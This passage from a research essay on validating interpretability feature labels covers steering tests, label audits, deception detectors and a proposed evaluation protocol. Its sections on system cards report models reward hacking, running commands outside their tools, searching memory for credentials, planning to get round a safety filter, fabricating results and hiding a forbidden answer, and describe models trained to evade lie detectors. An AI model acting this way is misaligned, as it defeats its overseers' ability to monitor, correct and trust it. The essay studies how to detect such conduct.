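The team then read examples. Nearly all the strongest activations were references to the bridge, and the weaker ones included similar bridges and other tourist attractions. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text), and the strong ones scored highly. As a rough test of sensitivity, the team tried the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and the feature fired strongly every time. Working across languages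 is impressive, but that sentence is a very clear reference to the bridge, and the feature might still miss passing mentions.

Finally, they fixed the feature at ten times its highest observed strength while the model answered a question. The model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

### What changing a feature adds

Examples of inputs show what a feature correlates with, whereas an intervention tests whether the feature affects the output. The label could have failed this test, because Templeton and colleagues had based it only on inputs that activate the feature, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that a feature's input and output labels can be unrelated. When Templeton and colleagues changed the feature in a conversation where it was inactive, the model could have started talking about tourism or produced nonsense.

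The same SAE study gives better evidence for the label of a less famous feature, one for errors in code. The feature fired on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar bugs in two other programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fired on division by zero, so "typos in code" was too narrow a label. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model reported an error in correct code. When they set it to a large negative value, the model responded to code with a real bug by giving the output that the corrected code would have produced. Changing the feature in both directions and testing an input on which it should not fire rules out far more alternative explanations than a single amplification does.

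For a few cases, Templeton and colleagues also computed a direction by subtracting the model's activity on unrelated examples from its activity on relevant ones. Most of these directions failed to change the output as expected, even where the SAE feature succeeded, so not every related direction would have worked. Random directions would be another useful control.

### Rival explanations

A successful demonstration can have several explanations. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that an intervention may change many unintended behaviours, that it may work on one input and fail on a similar one, and that several features may produce the same effect. They cite a feature for refusing requests, identified from chat data, that failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

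Templeton and colleagues give an example of different features with the same effect. They asked the model to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although it can't do this. When they amplified a feature for internal conflict, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. Amplifying a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. Anyone who had tried only one of these features could have presented it as the one that controls the model's honesty.

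Amplifying a feature to ten times its maximum takes it far outside normal use, and may produce effects that it never has otherwise. In their demonstrations, Templeton and colleagues amplified features to between two and 20 times their maximum. A researcher who can try several strengths and publish one has more chances of getting a striking output. Silencing a feature where it naturally fires, as Liu and Deng did, avoids unnatural strengths, though the effects are usually less dramatic.

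Even a consistent effect at moderate strength wouldn't show how the model normally works. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that steering, meaning changing a feature to influence the output, identifies a way to control a behaviour. It doesn't show whether the model normally relies on that feature to produce the behaviour. When Templeton and colleagues amplified a secrecy feature to five times its maximum, the model's written reasoning included a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret. The feature can therefore cause secretive behaviour, but it may be inactive when the model leaves out a product defect without steering.

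### The dispute over qualitative research

Some interpretability researchers think that striking examples deserve more trust than statisticians would give them. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn argue that interpretability is so young that researchers don't yet know what to measure. They add that a number can hide most of what is in the data, and that carefully measuring the wrong thing only looks rigorous. In their own group, summary statistics made a change to SAE training look promising until somebody inspected the features and found that the statistics were misleading.

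Olah and Jermyn test a qualitative finding by looking for what they call the "signal of structure", a pattern too complex to be noise that could only have come from the thing under study. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope, the finding was real even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens first. Olah and Jermyn therefore accept that a cherry-picked example can be good evidence, but they warn that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with this kind of research.

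Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, had earlier made nearly the opposite complaint, that the field relies too much on intuition and on pictures that give people a feeling of understanding whether or not the pictures are accurate. They compare visual inspection to a Rorschach test, in which people see what they already believe. They consider intuition a good place to start, but think researchers should turn it into a hypothesis that an experiment could refute and state what they would expect to see if the hypothesis were false.

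Their main example is saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a model's decision. Many of these maps looked convincing, but in one study they cite, several methods produced almost the same maps after researchers replaced the model's learned parameters with random ones. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all, often gave similar pictures. In another study they cite, maps didn't help people predict a model's answers.

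The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Olah and Jermyn also mention saliency maps as a case where the striking structure comes mostly from the image. The same objection applies to top-activating passages, because text is also full of structure, and annotators in the BERT study found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons. A page of similar passages therefore doesn't meet Olah and Jermyn's test.

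The Golden Gate demonstration probably passes this test, because such a specific output is very unlikely to occur by chance. If an irrelevant feature had a one-in-a-million chance of making the model call itself the Golden Gate Bridge, a researcher who tried 50 irrelevant features would have only a 0.005% chance of seeing this, so the number of attempts hardly matters. The label "withholding information" is much easier to match by accident, since an evasive answer, a spy story or a short reply might count. If an irrelevant feature had a 2% chance of appearing to match, a researcher who tried 50 would have a 64% chance of at least one apparent success. The number of attempts therefore matters a great deal for abstract labels, and Leavitt and Morcos have the better argument there.

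Shared benchmarks also affect whose work gets attention. Without one, attention tends to go to large, well-known groups, and someone with an unfashionable method has to justify every assumption before anyone looks at the results. A good score can get that person a hearing. An outsider might, for instance, have asked whether amplifying a feature works better than telling the model to talk about the bridge. Benchmarks can also keep a field making small improvements to old ideas, but the large groups have the resources to build new benchmarks when the questions change.

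### Wording that goes beyond the method

A paper can overstate what a sound demonstration shows. Joshi and colleagues audited 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers, using three levels to compare the strength of each claim's wording with what its method could establish.

| Level | Typical method | Wording at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Recording what a feature fires on | "fires on", "predicts" |
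| Intervention | Amplifying or silencing a feature | "influences", "is sufficient for" |
| Counterfactual | Testing whether a component was necessary | "encodes", "represents", "the mechanism" |

Of the 185 scorable claims, 99 (53.5%) were worded at a higher level than their method. Most were one level too high, but 23 were two levels too high, as when a paper records what a feature fires on and concludes that it "represents" a concept. The problem was as common in the body of papers as in abstracts, so lack of space doesn't explain it.

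The exact percentage is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 did the original annotation under human oversight, and when seven language models repeated it with fixed instructions, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. The percentage depends heavily on how words like "encodes" are classified, since many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that information is present. Joshi and colleagues put it at the highest level in the audit, but their checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. Leaving out 12 claims that rested only on such conventional phrases lowers the figure to 47%. They also chose the papers to cover the main types of method, not at random, and haven't published the list.

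Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the audit as evidence that the findings themselves are untrustworthy. The audit is better evidence that readers can easily conclude more than an experiment established. A set of examples would support saying that the withholding feature "fires on passages in which somebody withholds information", but not that it "represents withholding".

### How to report a chosen example

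Researchers can keep publishing striking features if they explain how they chose them. Instead of writing only "We found a feature for withholding information", they could write "We looked at the 50 features that fired most strongly on 20 prompts about secrets, and chose the one with the clearest examples", so that readers can judge how much luck could have contributed. They should count the features they rejected after a quick look, and also report any steering strengths or prompts they tried and dropped.

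Showing a random sample beside a hand-picked example lets readers see how unusual the example is. Templeton and colleagues partly did this. They linked each feature to a larger random set of its activations and separately compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. A paper on withholding could print its chosen feature next to ten drawn at random from the same 50 candidates, with passages from the whole range of activation strengths. Bouchacourt and Brison could have added 30 features from outside their top 60.

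Papers should report failures alongside successes. Templeton and colleagues call one of their examples, about the basketball player Kobe Bryant, "somewhat cherry-picked", and say that the same analysis sometimes revealed nothing interesting on other prompts. Counts would be even more useful, because readers could then tell a method that works on 35 of 40 prompts from one that works on five.

Before changing a feature, researchers should also write down what they expect to happen. For example, they might ask the model to repeat a list of five product defects and predict that at least 30 of 100 answers will leave out a defect when they set the withholding feature to twice its usual maximum, compared with fewer than ten when they amplify a comparison feature of matched size. Readers who don't know which feature was amplified would count the omissions. If the model tells spy stories but still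 lists all five defects, the prediction has failed, and the researchers can't redefine withholding afterwards to include spy stories.

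## Labels used as evidence about model safety

Feature labels now contribute to judgments about whether a model is safe. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that safety evaluations inform decisions about whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards it needs, and what the next round of safety training should focus on. Anthropic also examines its models' internal activity, partly because a model might behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. A wrong label can then mislead people who never see the examples it was based on.

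### The Mythos Preview system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes this kind of monitoring. Researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. They looked for features matching concepts they had chosen in advance, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) and evaluation awareness (recognising a test). An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting examples to find these features. The team added others that had stood out in individual transcripts (records of what the model read, wrote and did in a session).

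Transcripts reached human reviewers in four steps.

1. The team periodically sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and recorded the highest strength of the chosen features in each one.
2. They flagged a transcript if this strength was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set.
3. A pipeline based on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts. The team removed groups in which a feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction about it.
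4. They filtered the remaining groups for concerning behaviour, and people read the worst ones.

The third step is rightly meant to separate the topic of a text from the model's own conduct. But the threshold in the second step would flag about 1% of ordinary transcripts for each feature, even if the model did nothing wrong. If the rule applies to each feature separately and there are 20 unrelated features, about 18% of ordinary transcripts will exceed at least one threshold. Claude therefore probably has to discard many false flags in the third step. Anthropic's account of the pipeline doesn't report how many flags were correct or how often the third step removed a real problem.

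The table lists some of the published episodes. The first three came from this pipeline, and the others came from closer studies of internal coding sessions.

| What the model did | Labels or topics of features that fired |
|---|---|
| Searched the file system for the criteria used to score its work | "Strategic manipulation" |
| Found a way to run commands outside the tools it had been given | "Snooping and stealthy investigation", "security bypass" |
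| Emptied some files because it had no tool to delete them | "Guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" |
| Searched a running program's memory for login credentials | "Unsafe and risky code" |
| Saw a forbidden answer by accident, used it and hid this | Cheating, avoiding suspicion, strategic manipulation |

Anthropic prints each feature's top-activating examples and the output tokens it promotes beside its label, and it also steered some features. In the credential search, weakening the "unsafe and risky code" feature made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Moderately strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model more often stopped and refused. Anthropic attributes this to the feature carrying both the idea of the risky act and a negative association with it. A reviewer therefore can't tell from its activation alone whether the feature is encouraging or discouraging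 the act.

Some of the card's interpretations are careful. In one session, features for policy violations and secrecy fired as the model wrote out a plan to get around a safety filter. Anthropic concludes that these features tracked the attempted circumvention but didn't show that the model considered it wrong. The interpretation of the emptied files goes further, saying that the model internally represented ignoring the restriction as morally wrong. A feature labelled "guilt and shame" might instead respond to awkward workarounds or to the language of apology. Someone who already knows the label and the misconduct would find this hard to notice.

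Anthropic also treats the absence of active features as evidence. The forbidden answer appeared because the model had written a database query that was too broad. No concerning features were active at the time, and Anthropic takes this to suggest that the mistake was accidental. It may well have been, but the inference requires features that would have activated if the model had planned it. Tian and colleagues found that even features with excellent automatic scores can fail to activate on most of the passages that resemble their own examples.

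### From fixed labels to free text

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with" SAE features and other interpretability methods. By April, it was using these methods to monitor training on a larger scale. It was also using a newer method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which needs no list of labelled features.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a natural language autoencoder (NLA) as two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at one token and writes a short explanation in ordinary language. The reconstructor receives only this explanation and tries to recover the numbers. Training rewards the verbalizer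 for explanations that make the reconstruction more accurate. The trained NLAs' reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the original numbers.

This objective doesn't require the explanations to be true or even readable. To make them readable, the team first trained the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude, but its explanations still contain many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were right more often than those that appeared once. The team could check claims about the input against the text, but they couldn't do this for claims about the model itself, such as that it "wants to mislead the user".

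Free text also makes it harder to apply the methods used to evaluate labels. If a feature has the fixed label "withholding information", researchers can test that label once on a thousand passages and know roughly how far to trust it. An NLA writes a new explanation every time, so researchers have to evaluate the whole process, including whoever or whatever interprets the explanations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested transcripts for evaluation awareness. They took explanations from 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if a grading model found awareness in any of them. Two of the authors graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the model on 97%. Agreement that high can still leave many transcripts wrongly counted as aware, because one mistaken grade out of 50 is enough. If the grader wrongly found awareness in 1% of explanations, independently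 each time, it would flag 39% of unaware transcripts.

The real error rate must be much lower than that, because the method flagged only two of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the method had apparently detected the topic rather than the model's view of its own situation. The researchers treat this 4% as an approximate noise floor and report that ten of 16 evaluations exceeded 5%. But with only 50 transcripts, the true floor could be from about 1% to 13%, so a result slightly above 5% might be only noise.

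The better evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers changed the prompts or the model. The measure generally fell when they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and it rose or fell as expected when they steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness. They conclude that the measure is useful for comparisons but isn't calibrated, so a score of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

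The researchers also compared NLAs with SAEs in an auditing exercise. They trained a model to exploit errors in a scoring system, then asked an AI agent to work out why the model behaved oddly. Agents with an NLA could find the cause without seeing the training data, but an SAE didn't reliably help in any version of the exercise. The NLA may have done better partly because it started as a copy of the model under investigation, which had already learned about those errors.

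### What later cards do

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 relies on NLAs in its section on the model's internal activity. An investigator based on Claude reads each transcript with access to an NLA and looks for places where the NLA's explanations differ from what the model wrote. Claude then groups the findings, and people review the groups. Anthropic used the same approach for Claude Opus 5.

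One of the resulting groups is named "suppressing a material caveat", for cases where the model appears to consider a caveat important but leaves it out. This label makes nearly the same claim about conduct as "withholding information". Another group concerns fabrication. In a chat where it could not run code, the model reported that one version of a game strategy had won "in my runs", while the NLA's explanations described an invented experiment. The transcript alone proves that the result was false. The NLA's explanations add the claim that the model knew this, which is plausible but much harder to check.

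The order of the steps also changed. In April, people chose which transcripts to read based on high feature strengths, so the method could in principle find misconduct that looked innocent. In September, the investigator read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged. This produces fewer false alarms but can't find deception that the monitoring missed. Anthropic concludes that none of the patterns indicates a significant misalignment concern. That conclusion is about flagged behaviour, mostly from an early version of the model, so it offers little reassurance about misconduct that nobody had noticed.

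By November, a judge was scoring these findings numerically. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In an automated audit described in the card, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 is supposed to mean that the awareness is connected to something the model chose to do. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection seems fair, since only an intervention could test the connection.

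### Two results on deception features

Two studies from 2025 appear to disagree about whether features with deception labels can detect lies. In *The Secret Agenda*, 38 models played a game they could win by lying about their secret role, and all of them lied at least once. SAE features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the lies. Only one of the features examined, labelled "secrecy in interactions", fired reliably.

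The researchers also tried steering more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B, but the model kept lying whether they turned the features up or down. They could stop the model from mentioning bananas by turning down a banana feature with the same tool, so the steering itself worked. The study is preliminary, with as few as two trials for some models in the game.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, got a more encouraging result with 1,598 SAE features whose labels contained words such as "lie" or "deceit". They trained a simple classifier to tell lies from truthful answers using each feature's highest, lowest and average activation over a response. Its AUC was 0.903, while a classifier that used the model's raw activations, without features or labels, reached 0.993.

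Both results can be true, mainly because the studies used the labels differently. *The Secret Agenda* tested whether an individual feature fires when its label suggests it should. Cundy and Gleave used the labels only to choose features, and a classifier then learned from thousands of marked examples how to combine them. It could give a feature called "deceit" no weight, or count its activity as a sign of honesty. The classifier received 4,794 numbers, three for each of 1,598 features, so it could detect lies well even if hardly any label was accurate.

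In a second experiment in *The Secret Agenda*, researchers gave a model 149 prompts about insider trading and looked for features that separated responses in which it made the trade from refusals. The best features had labels such as "quantity fields in structured data" and "securities market regulation", none of which mentioned dishonesty. They may have distinguished the two groups because a response that makes a trade contains order details and a refusal doesn't.

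The lies used to train the classifier also differed from those in the game. In one of Cundy and Gleave's examples, a company's app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one describes everything as normal. Other language models had written both answers in advance, so the classifier learned to recognise deceptive text from the activity of a model that was processing it. In the game, the model produced the lie itself in order to win.

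*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) shows how much a classifier's performance can depend on the kind of lie. The researchers trained classifiers on a model's internal activity and tested them on four other collections of lies. The table gives the AUC of a simple classifier that used a deeper layer of the model. The last column is for a classifier that had two advantages: it was trained on half of the same collection, and it used the model's activity after a follow-up question about deception.

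| Kind of lie | Trained on other material | Trained on the same collection |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about the model itself | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUC of 0.13 means that the classifier usually rated the truthful answers as more deceptive than the lies. The model's activity contained the information needed to tell them apart, but the pattern the classifier had learned from other lies was reversed for these answers. Moustafa and colleagues found that SAE features and raw activity performed about equally well in their comparison, so using an SAE is probably not the main problem.

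Researchers could test whether the labels helped Cundy and Gleave's classifier by retraining it on each of many random sets of 1,598 features. These sets would exclude features with deception labels and match the original features for how often they fire. If the random sets also averaged about 0.90, choosing features by their labels would have added nothing. If they averaged 0.70, the labels would have helped to find useful features, though any individual label could still be wrong. The comparison would be more informative on a new kind of lie, where the classifier could rely less on the style of its training examples.

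### Why most flags can be wrong

Lies were common in both studies, and exactly half of the responses in Cundy and Gleave's study were deceptive. Serious deception is presumably much rarer in ordinary use, so a flag would have a lower positive predictive value there.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 transcripts are deceptive. A feature that fires on 80% of those and on 0.5% of the rest correctly flags 80 transcripts and wrongly flags about 5,000, so only about 1.6% of its flags are correct. In a test set with equal numbers of deceptive and honest transcripts, 99.4% of its flags would be correct.

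Most of the improvement has to come from reducing false alarms. Even if the feature caught all 100 deceptive transcripts, only 2% of its flags would be right. The next table shows different false alarm rates, with the share of deceptive transcripts caught held at 80%.

| Honest transcripts flagged | False alarms | Correct flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 80 | 0.8% |
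| 0.5% | 5,000 | 80 | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 80 | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 80 | 44% |

Researchers can't reach the last row just by raising the threshold, because that usually lowers sensitivity. They also need very many honest transcripts to measure such low false alarm rates. A feature with no false alarms in 1,000 honest transcripts could still have a false alarm rate of 0.3%, or about 3,000 per million honest transcripts.

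A flag that is right 1.6% of the time is still useful, because reviewers need to read about 64 flagged transcripts on average to find a deceptive one, instead of 10,000 without the feature.

A flag is much more likely to be correct when the behaviour is common. In the Mythos Preview audits, Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, compared with about 0.3% in ordinary coding sessions. If the false alarm rate in the audits was close to 0.3%, most of the flags there were correct. Anthropic cautions that false alarms could be more common in high-stakes situations, which ordinary coding sessions don't represent.

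### What readers miss when real cases are rare

Readers of the 5,080 flagged transcripts would find almost nothing in most of them, which would make them more likely to miss the real cases. This is called the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, apparently because people give up sooner when they rarely find anything.

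The effect could be much larger or smaller when people read transcripts than when they search pictures. But if the same rates applied, readers would miss 24 of the 80 deceptive transcripts among the flags, instead of about six. A reader study in which half of the transcripts were deceptive would therefore overstate how well reviewers do in practice.

Filtering the flags before human review can help with this. Suppose a model discards 98% of the false alarms but also 10% of the real cases. Reviewers then see 72 deceptive transcripts among about 172, close to the balanced condition in the experiment. If they miss 7%, they find 67. Without the filter, they would have found only 56 of the original 80. A filter like the one in the Mythos Preview pipeline could therefore help reviewers find more real cases even though it discards some. It would do harm if it consistently discarded one kind of deception,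 such as omissions that look like ordinary short answers.

### False alarms and misses in a release decision

If a flag leads only to a human review, a false alarm wastes some of the reviewer's time. At ten minutes each, 5,000 false alarms would take about 830 hours, which is a lot of work but possible for a large developer. A missed case could lead the developer to release a model that deceives some of its users. If missing a real case is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary review, any flag with more than a 0.1% chance of being right is worth reviewing, so flags with a 1.6% chance are well worth it.

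The same flag is wrong more than 98% of the time, so it would be a poor reason to delay a release or retrain the model before anyone has read the transcript. False alarms also do more harm when developers use a label to explain a known incident. If "guilt and shame" is the wrong label, they may try to correct a motive that the model doesn't have.

Developers can learn that a model deceives people without finding every deceptive transcript, so a feature that misses scattered cases can still be useful for a release decision. If the feature activates on 80% of deceptive transcripts and readers recognise 70% of those, each transcript has a 56% chance of being discovered, and the chance of discovering none out of 100 independent cases is practically zero. But if every case is a strategic lie of the kind that left most of the features in *The Secret Agenda* inactive, developers could read all 5,000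 false alarms and still conclude that the model is honest. Before they treat a lack of detections as reassuring, they therefore need to know which kinds of deception the feature misses, which they can't learn from its average sensitivity.

Developers can also create such a blind spot by using a detector in training and then relying on it afterwards. Cundy and Gleave trained models in a setting that rewarded undetected lies more than the truth and penalised detected lies. In some versions, the models learned to evade the detector and lied more than 85% of the time, but training with a sufficiently accurate detector produced mostly honest models. Anthropic never used feature strengths as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview, but it sometimes fixed training problems it had found using the features. This is much weaker pressure than in the experiment. Still, the fixes may remove only the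 kinds of misconduct that the features detect, so later inactivity in those features could be weaker evidence of good behaviour.

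## A proposed protocol for safety-relevant labels

Developers who are reassured when a feature does not activate need evidence that its label is right for that purpose. No accepted standard specifies what this evidence should be. The nine proposed steps below combine the medical methods with the better parts of existing label studies.

1. Write down the claim and what would count against it.
2. Fix the rules for sampling features and inputs.
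3. Add controls and near misses, which are inputs that resemble the concept but lack it.
4. Train the readers and blind them.
5. Choose the main measure and the pass mark before anyone sees results.
6. Analyse the results by reader and by feature.
7. Reveal the hidden information and discuss disagreements, without changing the result.
8. Report every exclusion.
9. Repeat the test when the model changes.

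Suppose the "withholding information" feature stays inactive, and a developer wants to cite this as evidence that a new model doesn't hide facts that its users ask for. The numbers in this example are invented.

### The claim and the sample

This use depends on a conduct claim, and the label alone is too vague to test. A testable version would be: "When the model answers a question about a document and leaves out a fact that the user asked for, without saying so, the feature's highest strength in the answer exceeds 3." An open refusal doesn't count, because the user knows that something is missing. An omission also doesn't count if the model no longer had access to the fact. Researchers can check this by continuing a copy of the conversation and asking about the fact directly. A correct reply shows that the model had access to the fact, but not that it left the fact out on purpose, so the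 claim doesn't cover intent.

The researchers prepare 400 tasks, each with a document and a list of the facts the user requests, such as five product defects. They use 100 tasks in a pilot to refine the definition and choose the strength threshold, and set the other 300 aside. The model then answers each of those 300 tasks 20 times. A program compares each answer with the task's list and provisionally marks it complete or incomplete.

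Suppose 160 tasks each produce at least one complete and one incomplete answer. The researchers draw one of each at random from every task, without looking at how strongly the feature fires, to avoid verification bias. Both answers in a pair come from the same prompt, so a feature that responds only to the subject of the document should fire equally on both.

The claim concerns one named feature, so the researchers don't need to sample features, but they should report how many candidates they considered. A study of labels in general needs a random sample of features and should report how many each earlier filter removed. For example, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) removed image features that fired very often, hardly ever or mainly on backgrounds. It then drew 1,000 at random from those that could supply five suitable pairs of images, and GPT-5.6-Terra predicted which image in each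 pair activated the feature more.

### Controls and readers

The study also includes 120 near misses, 40 of each kind: answers that deliver bad news in full, complete summaries of documents about people who keep secrets, and complete answers that are very short. If the feature fires on many of these, it probably responds to something other than withholding.

For comparison, a computer records how strongly 20 random directions and 20 other SAE features activate on the same answers, using thresholds chosen the same way in the pilot. These controls add no reading time because readers judge the answers without seeing any features. If several controls perform as well as the withholding feature, the result is not evidence for its label.

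For some concepts, existing annotations can replace the readers. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compare SAE features with concepts that people had already marked in images. They also built pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute, a stricter version of a near miss. Withholding has no comparable annotations, and it is hard to change whether an answer withholds something without changing anything else.

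Six readers from outside the team judge the answers, with three readers per answer. They first practise on 30 pilot answers and discuss their mistakes. In the main study, they see the document, the request and the answer, and choose "complete", "leaves something out" or "can't tell". They don't know how strongly the feature fired, which answers are near misses, how common omissions are, or what the other readers chose. Each reader also judges 20 answers a second time, with new ID numbers.

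The 440 answers need 1,320 readings, and the repeats add 120. At four minutes each, the reading takes 96 hours. Four hours of training per reader brings the total to 120 hours.

### How a pass mark can go wrong

A pass mark can be so strict that almost nothing could meet it, as a recent medical study illustrates. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models that answer questions about scans use the visible evidence. The researchers erased lesions with image-editing software and asked the models whether each lesion was present. Nine commercial models still reported the lesion on 41% to 62% of 219 erased images.

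These answers are mistakes only if the lesions were really gone, so specialists looked at a sample of images without knowing which were altered. The team set a criterion for each editing tool before seeing any of the specialists' answers. It would accept the erasures if the upper 95% confidence limit on the share that specialists called "present" was at most 10%.

With 36 erased images per tool, the erasures could pass only if readers reported no lesions. The exact upper limit for zero reports in *n* images is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*), which is 9.7% for 36 images, and a single report would raise it to 14.5%. With a larger sample, the erasures could still pass after a few reports.

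| Erased images needed | Reports allowed with a 10% limit |
|---|---|
| 36 | 0 |
| 54 | 1 |
| 70 | 2 |
| 85 | 3 |
| 114 | 5 |

A sample smaller than 36 cannot pass, even with zero reports. In an earlier round, two trainee doctors read 32 erased images under the same 10% limit. If the team counted by image, the erasures could not have passed, because zero reports out of 32 would still give an upper confidence bound of 10.9%.

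Even with 36 images, the criterion allows no mistakes by readers. If specialists wrongly saw a lesion in 2% of perfect erasures, a perfect tool would pass only 48% of the time. Their real error rate may be higher, because they called the finding present on 5 of 36 unedited images that supposedly had no lesion. At that rate, a perfect tool would pass about one time in 200. The planned rule for radiology images is more lenient, because it counts a lesion as present only if two radiologists both see it. However, only one of them had finished. A pilot with unedited images would have shown how strict the criterion was.

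The strictness did not change this result. The specialists judged the finding still present in 16 of 36 erasures made with one tool and 17 of 36 with the other, so both tools clearly failed. Gurram and colleagues report this failure and then analyse the 20 erasures from the first tool that the specialists had accepted. The nine models still reported the finding on 43% of those. The team discloses that it wrote the rule for this analysis after the radiologist had finished but before running the analysis. It also discloses that it had not planned to look at the radiologist's answers so early, and that two of the four readers who finished are co-authors.

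### Pass marks for the withholding feature

The developer wants to treat an inactive feature as a sign that an answer is complete, so the main measure is the miss rate, the share of incomplete answers on which the feature doesn't activate. The feature passes if the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate is at most 20%. With 160 incomplete answers, this allows up to 21 misses, or 13%. A feature with a true miss rate of 10% would pass about 92% of the time, while one with a true miss rate of 15% would pass about 30% of the time. A developer who can't accept 20% as the worst plausible miss rate needs a stricter threshold and more answers.

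The second condition is that the upper limit for firing on near misses must be at most 10%, which allows the feature to fire on up to five of 120 near misses. Requiring both conditions makes a label less likely to pass by luck, so testing twice needs no statistical correction, but it also makes failing by bad luck more likely. A feature that misses 10% of omissions and fires on 3% of near misses would meet both conditions about 78% of the time.

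The plan should state the marks as percentages, because the readers may classify some answers differently from the program that sorted them. If they confirm only 140 of the 160 omissions, the number of misses allowed falls to 18. The plan must also specify how to count answers without a majority verdict. A cautious rule would count them against the label in both conditions.

Even a label that passes may produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use if withholding is rare there.

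### From results to the next model

Suppose the readers confirm all 160 omissions and the feature misses 18 of them, which meets the main pass mark. The label still fails because the feature also fires on 14 of the 120 near misses, 11 of which are answers that deliver bad news in full. The researchers could propose "omitted facts or bad news" instead, but they would need to test it on fresh answers because they used the old ones to come up with it.

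The limits above account for chance in which answers were sampled, but not in which readers were chosen. The researchers should therefore recalculate the miss rate separately from each reader's verdicts, and estimate the overall uncertainty with the variance formula for readers and cases. If one reader's verdicts give a miss rate of 9% and another's give 17%, the definition may need work even though the combined result passed. The researchers should also list the results for all 40 control features, because an average could hide one that did better than the withholding feature.

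Once the verdicts are final, the readers learn where the feature fired and discuss their disagreements. For example, two readers may have accepted "some minor issues remain" as a mention of the fifth defect while the third did not. They can agree on how to treat such wording in the next study, but they do not change the recorded verdicts.

The report should account for all 400 tasks: 100 in the pilot, 160 in the main test and 140 excluded because 20 attempts at each never produced both kinds of answer. Suppose the model always gave a complete answer to 132 of the excluded tasks and always left out the same fact in the other eight. Those eight may be the most serious cases of withholding, but the paired design excludes them, so the researchers should test the feature on them separately.

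Each new version of the model needs a new test, even if its developer keeps the same SAE. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained an SAE on one small language model and applied it to another that differed only in its random starting point. The SAE reconstructed the second model's activity worse than a constant guess would, until McCann rotated that activity to match the first model. McCann reports that the same explanation holds for versions saved at different points in one training run.

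An ordinary update may change much less. As a quick check, the developer can run the 440 stored answers through the new model and see whether the feature still fires on the same ones, without anyone having to read them. But the old model wrote those answers, so testing how the new model behaves requires new answers and new verdicts.

### How much evidence each use needs

The full protocol would be excessive for a researcher who is only deciding which features to examine next. At that stage, a wrong label wastes only an afternoon, and the arguments for qualitative research are strongest.

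| Use of the label | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Guiding exploration | Random examples from the whole range of strengths, and a note of how the researcher found the feature |
| Supporting a published finding | A written claim, fresh inputs, controls, and at least two blinded readers with their agreement reported |
| Choosing transcripts for human review | The same, plus a random check of transcripts that the label did not flag |
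| Supporting a release decision | All nine steps, with readers from outside the team |

A label can move down this table without anyone deciding that it should. A researcher may name a feature "withholding information" just to find it again, and a year later a colleague may cite that name to explain an incident. Storing the level of evidence beside each label in the database would make this change in use harder to overlook.

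### Other proposals for standards

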